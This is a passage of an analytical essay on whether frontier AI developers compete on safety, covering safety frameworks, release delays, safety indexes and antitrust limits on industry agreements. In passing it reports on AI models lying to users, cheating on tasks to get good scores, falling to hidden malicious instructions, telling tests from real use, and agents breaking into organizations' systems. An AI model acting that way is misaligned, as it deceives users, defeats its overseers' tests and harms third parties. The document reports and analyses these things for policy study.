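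Few buyers would pay extra to protect a stranger, but Euro NCAP combined the stranger's safety and the buyer's in one rating, so carmakers that wanted five stars had to provide both.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers can compete on safety too. He says Anthropic has tried since its founding to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. If Anthropic succeeds, rivals should copy it, in what he calls a "race to the top".

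In a second essay that November, he described one way this happens. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and can judge a developer's practices better than most customers can. But researchers can only reward practices they know about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi also suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, its rivals would get a false idea of what recruits care about.

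Zvi mainly objects that Anthropic has to build ever more powerful models to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He thinks even the best safety practices in the industry are far from adequate, so he considers this a bad trade. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi accepts that it sometimes has.

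By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought investing in safety was enough. He wrote that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up.

### Zuckerberg's case for competition

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed in a post on 15 September, arguing that developers already have good reasons to be careful. People won't want AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, if the agents don't do what they ask, and a company whose system causes harm can be sued. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes his prediction: "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind".

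Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse model. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed the model's release for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg also supported independent evaluators. He said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people rather than to AI that improves itself, and suggested that other developers do the same.

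Zuckerberg's argument covers faults that users notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. It applies less well to the hospital in the earlier example, because an attacker also wants the agent to follow instructions. He would presumably point to the threat of a lawsuit, but the hospital would first have to find out whose model did the damage.

### Do customers choose models for safety?

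Opinion polls offer some evidence that customers might choose AI products for their safety, but the people polled were giving their opinion of government policy. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. But someone who wants strict rules for every developer may still use whichever chatbot writes the best emails.

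The best evidence from actual behaviour comes from a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped doing business with Anthropic and signed a contract with OpenAI. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart. Some consumers do act on principle. But they were reacting to how a customer might use a model rather than to how safe the model was, and a one-day jump doesn't show how many stayed away.

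The Pentagon, a far larger customer than any of them, had punished a developer for having too many restrictions but had been relaxed about a developer having too few. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It awarded similar contracts to three other developers at the same time and had probably chosen all four before the posts appeared, but it didn't drop xAI because of them.

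Market shares don't show whether customers chose a company for its safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 25%. Anthropic was known for its safety work, but Menlo attributed much of the company's success to how well its models wrote software.

The hacking incidents of 2026 might have been a better test if only one developer had been involved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. A customer who wanted to punish one of these companies would have had trouble finding a leading rival whose models had not done the same. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest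 stock market debut on record.

### How rivals entered the safety frameworks

Two developers say in their safety frameworks that they may relax their own safety requirements if a rival is careless. If customers rewarded safety strongly, a careful developer would benefit from having a careless rival.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

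OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one model, withholding them in another prevents little. This is true only when the two models are equally useful to an attacker and equally easy to obtain. The clause also lets the least careful company affect every other company's level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could reduce its own to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, provided OpenAI itself judged the extra risk to be small.

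In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. It also promised to publish a plan for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

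Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world more dangerous, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense when its competitors were racing ahead.

That could be right, and nobody can test it in advance. But outsiders can no longer check whether the promise is kept, because Anthropic decides whether it is far enough ahead. The promise also no longer applies when a rival is close behind. That is when it mattered most, because a developer is then under the greatest pressure to take risks, as in the race that Armstrong and his colleagues modeled.

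Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that some of the four developers made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

### Delays that cost something

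Developers still held models back in the autumn of 2026, after weakening these promises. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the flagship model it had launched that month. Fladgate reports that in tests the model was good at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour.

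OpenAI kept selling the earlier model, and Zvi reports in *AI #195* that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November. Shelving the release therefore left OpenAI with a slightly older product for a few weeks. Customers also had a direct interest in the decision, since they don't want to pay for a model that lies to them. Zuckerberg argues that competition will correct this kind of fault, and here it may have done so.

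Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

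Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of it. Better security benefits outsiders, who would be in danger if a thief stole the model and removed its safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. The company had also just released a new model and had completed its stock market debut eleven days earlier, so this was about as easy a time to wait as it could have chosen.

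The announcement was partly a response to a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture.

A company that delays voluntarily is still free to decide which checks to skip. In the same month that Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate describes this as a first for a major model.

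Meta's experience suggests that a developer can be cautious without falling behind for long. It delayed Muse for months, but its models had reached the frontier by October. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, was more pessimistic, concluding that a coordinated slowdown fails if one party won't comply, and that Zuckerberg wouldn't. Both readings fit the evidence so far. Developers will accept delays of weeks or months that they can make up later, but none of these cases required a developer to fall behind permanently.

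### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year to put reputational pressure on developers. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using letter grades and deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then averaged their grades.

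| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's fall to a C sounds worse than it was, because it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Still, of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, three kept the same grade and four got worse. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely powerful AI.

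The law seems at least as likely as pressure from the index to have caused Meta's better grade. The institute notes that developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The index has had more obvious success in getting companies to answer questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies completed the survey for the first time in the previous edition.

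Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, four of the nine companies, didn't answer the latest survey, according to NDTV. Mistral, which came last, said the index wasn't suited to companies like itself that let people download and modify their models. This is a fair objection to some indicators, since Mistral can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. But being unable to monitor use is also a reason to take more care before release, and it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. Low grades for the companies that didn't answer may reflect their secrecy as well as the danger they pose.

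The top grade is open to question too. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) points out that the highest-ranked company also faced questions about whether the American military had used its technology in an attack on an Iranian girls' school that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work but still gave it a B- for current harms, the best grade in that area. An average can hide disagreement about what matters most, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

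Euro NCAP's results don't depend on anyone's opinion in this way, so two laboratories that crash the same model should get nearly the same numbers. Two panels of AI experts, however, could read the same documents and reasonably disagree by a full grade.

### What an AI crash test would have to measure

The index mostly grades companies rather than the particular models customers buy. A closer equivalent of a crash test appeared in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, 17 sets of tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan runs on models acting as agents. One set measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

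Another test hides malicious instructions in text that a model has to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Google therefore had one of the worst models on one hazard and the best on another, which its single C in the index doesn't show.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, but it has business ties to the industry. It built 12 other tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's poor result in the public tests is some reassurance that these ties did not bias the findings. Kolter hopes the tracker will start its own race to the top.

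Even good scores on such tests can mislead. If every further round of 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 rounds against Gemini 4 Argon would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. This is another reason to report attackers' effort as well as their success rate.

Publishing the tests is also harder for AI. A carmaker that knows every detail of a crash test still has to build a stronger car, but a developer can train a model on published test questions without making it safer in general. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in emissions tests with software that reduced pollution only during tests. Evaluators could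 publish their methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret and replace them often.

The largest gap is that nobody has shown that an AI model with a better safety score causes less harm in the world, as the Swedish studies did for cars. Hardly any records exist that could settle the question. Police record both cars in a collision, but it can be hard to tell whose AI agent was involved in an incident. When AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website in September 2026, the research organization Transluce saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say whose they were.

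Developers' own disclosures aren't comparable either. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations, whereas Google disclosed its break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked. A company that searches hard will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. To compare models fairly, researchers would need every developer to have the same duty to search for incidents, and they would need to know which model caused each incident and how much people had used each model. Usage matters because a model with ten break-ins in a billion hours of work has a lower rate than one with five in a million hours.

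A rating would also have to protect people who never use the model, as Euro NCAP's rating does for pedestrians. Customers would probably look first at whether a model resists hidden instructions and does its work honestly, because they are harmed when it doesn't. If the top rating also required a model to be hard to use for attacks on strangers, developers would have a commercial reason to protect the hospital in the earlier example. That would work only if customers cared about the rating, and large buyers could help by requiring a minimum rating in their contracts.

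## When agreeing on safety breaks competition law or shuts out rivals

A crash rating can reward a carmaker only if the carmaker is free to do more than the law requires. Airlines decided in the late 1990s not to compete on safety so that they could share what they knew about dangers, and passengers benefited. But when companies promise not to compete on safety, they may also be agreeing that none of them will exceed the legal minimum. Each then saves money without losing customers to a more careful rival. American and European authorities have each accused carmakers of making such an agreement about exhaust fumes.

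### The smog case

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. American carmakers worked on the problem together through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. Every company could then fit a device that any one of them had invented, but each had little reason to invent one, because it couldn't sell the invention to its rivals or use it to get ahead of them.

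In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and fitting pollution controls, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to the complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the companies had agreed to assess outside inventors' patents jointly and to install new equipment only on dates they all accepted. The government described three delays:

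- In 1961 the companies agreed to wait until the 1963 models before fitting a device outside California that returns leaking engine fumes to the engine to burn. They could have fitted it a year earlier, and some were willing to.
- In 1962 and 1963 they held back an improved version of the device.
- In early 1964 they agreed to try to keep exhaust controls off Californian cars until the 1967 models, although at least some of them could have had the controls ready for 1966.

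The last of these plans failed. In June 1964 California approved four exhaust devices from companies outside the car industry, and under state law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could equip the 1966 models after all. The outside companies had ended the delay because they earned nothing from it. This episode is the most persuasive part of the government's account because it doesn't depend on what anyone said in private.

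No court ruled on the charges. The department agreed to a settlement in September 1969, over objections from Los Angeles County and several members of Congress, who wanted the evidence heard at a trial. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine. They accepted a ban on agreements to delay pollution controls or to restrict publicity about their research. They had to end the 1955 agreement and license the patents free to anyone who asked. They also needed an agency's written permission before filing a joint statement about whether they could meet its emission standards.

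### The AdBlue case

Unlike the American carmakers, the European ones admitted what they had done. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs. Many modern diesel cars remove them by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Cleaner exhaust requires more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Drivers dislike both, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the car.

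Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly for technical discussions about using AdBlue to clean exhaust. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and a shared estimate of average AdBlue consumption. The European Commission concluded that each company could then be confident that the others wouldn't clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though all of them had the technology to do so.

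In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. The companies hadn't fixed prices, and the Commission had found no sign that they coordinated on the cheating software Volkswagen used in emissions tests.

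BMW maintained that the talks had no influence on its cars. The Commission didn't have to prove otherwise, because European law treats some agreements as harmful by their nature. The case is therefore strong evidence of what competitors may not agree on, but weaker evidence of how much the talks increased air pollution.

The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discussing quality standards for AdBlue, or developing a software platform for dosing it. A carmaker that wanted cleaner exhaust could still use the common opening, but the agreed tank size limited how much AdBlue its cars could carry.

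### A testing bill that only large firms can afford

Companies can also harm competition by agreeing to a standard that demands too much, which economists call raising rivals' costs. The boiler-code and plastic-conduit cases involved attacks on a particular rival product, but an entry barrier (a cost or rule that burdens new or smaller firms more than large, established ones) can harm rivals without naming any of them.

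In an invented example, a rule requires every developer to run a set of safety tests that costs $20 million, whatever the developer's size. One developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, and two others have $100 million each. The tests cost the large developer 0.1% of its revenue and each small one 20%. If the rule forced one small developer to close, and its customers brought the large developer an extra $50 million in profit, the large developer would gain $30 million after paying for its tests, even if the tests never found a problem.

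A threshold can change who pays. In the table, only the large developer and one small developer have a model with dangerous abilities. A $200,000 screening test can identify such models.

| Rule | Large developer | Small developer, ordinary model | Small developer, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the full tests | 0.1% of revenue | 20% | 20% |
| Only developers with revenue above $500 million take them | 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing, and nobody tests the model |
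| Everyone is screened, and only dangerous models take the full tests | About 0.1% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| The same tests, with the total cost shared in proportion to revenue | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The revenue threshold protects small developers but doesn't account for how dangerous their models are. It also discourages growth, because a developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million would spend the whole increase on tests. A capability threshold requires tests of dangerous models, but a small developer with a safe way to run such a model might be unable to afford the tests to prove it. Sharing the cost solves that problem, but the large developer would pay about $40 million, twice the cost of its own tests, and would no doubt object to subsidising a rival.

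A safety standard is meant to keep out models that fail its tests, but it protects established firms if it keeps out safe models because their developers can't pay for the tests. A regulator could tell these cases apart by recording why developers withdrew.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, seems to use both kinds of threshold. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) describes audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a developer's duties would depend on what its system can do.

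The problem could grow as AI becomes cheaper to build. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If that cost fell from $200 million to $40 million, a $20 million testing bill would equal half the cost of building the model instead of a tenth.

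### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between AI developers, or at least to allow them. To allow them, the government would have to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some of the discussions, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported.

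OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

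Airlines are a good precedent for OpenAI's view because they share safety data and still compete on fares. But they haven't agreed to fly less, so they aren't a precedent for AI companies agreeing to slow development. Altman and Amodei may therefore both be right, if Altman meant talks about hazards and Amodei also wanted to discuss how fast to build new models.

By October, the request had grown. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

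Ferguson, who had warned of "moat digging", said that companies that were also lobbying for regulation were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had accused the large laboratories of forming a cartel, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

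Their suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any particular rule is bad. Established firms may welcome a rule that also protects the public, as aviation companies do when they support one strict standard for two markets. The testing example suggests it would be better to calculate what a proposed rule would cost the smallest developer it covers and see whether its supporters would agree to share that cost.

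Former officials from the other party didn't support an exemption either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous products.

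Private citizens can also enforce antitrust law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that subscribers will get less for their money. Much of their case rests on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three developers publicly agreed with him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

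Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, since each company could still go as fast as it liked. The subscribers may also struggle to prove that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case in which consumers said Google's search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Still, Amodei's worry about legal risk is easier to understand when a lawsuit followed within a week of the essay.

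### The bill and the agencies in December 2026

Two senators had proposed an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On 23 July, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences against certain national security risks, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The companies would still be liable for price-fixing and monopolization.

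The protection is limited. According to PolicyRisk, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the cooperation. Google's endorsement in the press release on Capitol Releases suggests a wider use, because the company also expects the bill to help with shared standards and benchmarks. A shared benchmark for detecting attacks might qualify as a defensive measure, but a joint delay in training new models almost certainly wouldn't.

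The Banks-Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had received no vote by late August. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defense bill. By early December, there was no sign that either the bill or the exemption had become law. If the Banks-Schiff bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

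The agencies had offered to talk with companies but had not issued rules. In September Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading laboratory with a concern could have a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes guidance the department announced on 3 December, but that guidance covers how prosecutors judge companies' internal controls on AI. There still seemed to be no antitrust guidance on safety cooperation.

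The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge the company's proposed plan. The Chamber chose the experts and did not name them, but their answers match what Kanter and Woodward said in public.

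Guidance tells companies what the agencies will do, but its one serious weakness is that courts can treat it only as persuasive in lawsuits brought by private parties or states, according to Mondaq. The four subscribers could therefore have sued even if the Justice Department had approved every conversation. This is the best argument for a statute like the Banks-Schiff bill, as long as it covers only the sharing of threats.

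### What competitors can safely agree on

Competitors can usually share information about hazards. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This information includes the signs of a known attack and ways to stop it, but not prices, output or business plans. Similarly, an AI developer could warn rivals about a prompt that defeats their safeguards without revealing when its next model will be ready.

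Competitors can also agree on how to test a product, and sometimes on a minimum standard for it. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among nearly all the companies selling washing machines in Europe to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers lost some cheap models, but the Commission expected them to recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. The companies could still compete on price and sell machines that used less energy than the agreement required.

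In discussing environmental performance, the washing machine makers agreed on a minimum, while the carmakers in the AdBlue case assured one another that nobody would do more than the minimum. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors draw this distinction for sustainability standards. They protect a standard only if companies remain free to exceed it and every interested competitor can take part in setting it.

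So an agreement on hazards, test methods or a minimum standard is defensible, but one that limits how far companies can exceed the minimum or controls who can enter the market is not. An agreement to keep quiet about safety would also be hard to defend, because a company has less reason to exceed the minimum if it can't tell customers that it has. Each airline may choose not to advertise its safety record, but a joint promise not to would resemble the limits on publicity that the 1969 settlement banned.

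Competition law applies to what members do as well as to what they write down. If developers agree on a minimum of 100 hours of testing and then exchange their plans, each may learn that none of the others intends to do more. They could avoid this by sending their plans to an independent body that publishes only the results.

### Would an agreed slowdown pass?

Whether a safety agreement breaks competition law or shuts out rivals depends on what the developers agree to. Suppose they promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that its safeguards prevent it from helping someone attack a hospital. This promise sets a minimum standard, and a developer that meets it in two months can release its model then, so each developer has a reason to work harder on safety than its rivals.

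Now suppose the developers promise not to start training their next models before January. This agreement fails the test that the car cases support, because a developer that solves the problem in November has to wait with everyone else, much as the American carmakers allegedly waited for a common installation date.

Supporters of a slowdown can fairly reply that the carmakers delayed safety equipment, whereas AI developers would delay the source of the danger. In Gan's model of a race between AI laboratories, a shared slower pace reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than raising the minimum level of safety spending did. An agreed slowdown could therefore benefit the public, unlike the agreement on AdBlue tanks.

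American law mostly rules out that reply. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing for work on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because companies can't defend an agreement that suppresses competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's experts cited the case and added that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition.

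The Court's rule is sensible for private agreements, even if the engineers had a point. Developers that set their own pace would consider their own profits and risks but not the effects on others, such as a patient who gets a new drug later or a hospital that avoids an attack. They would also have a reason to control who enters the market. If three leading developers slowed and a fourth didn't, the fourth would catch up, and the others would want to stop it, perhaps by asking chip makers not to supply it. According to Tom's Hardware, China's state-run *China Daily* compared the proposed agreement to a club that had written its rules before revealing who was invited. The paper has an obvious interest, but any rival outside the three companies planning a standards body could make the same complaint.

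A developer can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. Competitors can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. If Congress passes one, a public agency should set the pace and decide when the slowdown ends, apply the same conditions to newcomers, and let any developer spend more on safety than the law requires.

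## How the 2026 proposals for frontier AI standards measure up

By December 2026 there were four main arrangements for frontier AI. Three developers were planning an industry body in the United States, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. The European Union had a code of practice, and Australia's government had announced a law. These efforts became more urgent during the year because AI agents broke into several organizations' computer systems.

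How well each arrangement would protect the public depends on who writes the standard, what threshold it sets, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, which developers it covers, and what it leaves to competition.

### Hassabis's plan

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent and stable than a statute. Developers also wanted something more predictable.

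On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his proposal for a body like FINRA, backed by the US government and funded by AI developers. The body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

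At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Only the second stage would create a safety floor, because a developer could choose not to submit a dangerous model in the first. The floor therefore depends heavily on who decides that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If developers could delay that decision by disputing the test methods, the voluntary stage might last for years. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before release unless the body set a minimum.

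Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, from any country, downloadable or not, but to exempt start-ups and academic systems. Those aims could conflict if a start-up built a frontier model. TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A ban on American sales would hurt a company that wanted American customers, but it wouldn't stop people downloading a free model from a foreign website.

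The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan. Constantin (2026) found in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards. Amodei wanted to give the government more power than Hassabis did, and proposed a federal agency, modeled on the FAA, that could block a release.

Hassabis told the news site Axios that being tested would carry prestige because it would mark a developer as important. That gives developers a reason to take the test, but not to want it to be hard.

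Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested limiting developers' influence by letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the specifications that define a safe model. They also warned that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies. Such a body would need strong security before it received its first model.

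### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. According to Stan, it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new regulation, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

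The result was the plan for an industry body without government oversight, which the three companies tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would have four main jobs:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify auditors.

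The third job could be useful because many safety frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a developer has followed them. A common interpretation would make broken promises easier to spot. But SAFA could also interpret a vague promise so generously that every member would already comply with it.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members doubted that the center had enough resources. If SAFA took over the testing instead of adding to it, the government could lose its own source of evidence. The CPSC ran into this danger with infant sleepers, when it defended a weak limit for years while relying on the makers' reasoning.

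The group had discussed candidates for SAFA's leadership, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads the AI testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. SAFA hadn't approached everyone on the list. Judging by these names, it could attract people who understand the risks, but an adviser who sits on a member's board should take no part in decisions about that member.

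SAFA's funding and membership rules were also unclear. It would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, which gives it a lot of power over competitors. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers weren't expected to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. The three founders could set the threshold just above their rivals' models, so that those models escape assessment, or set it lower, so that their rivals have to pay for tests they had no part in designing.

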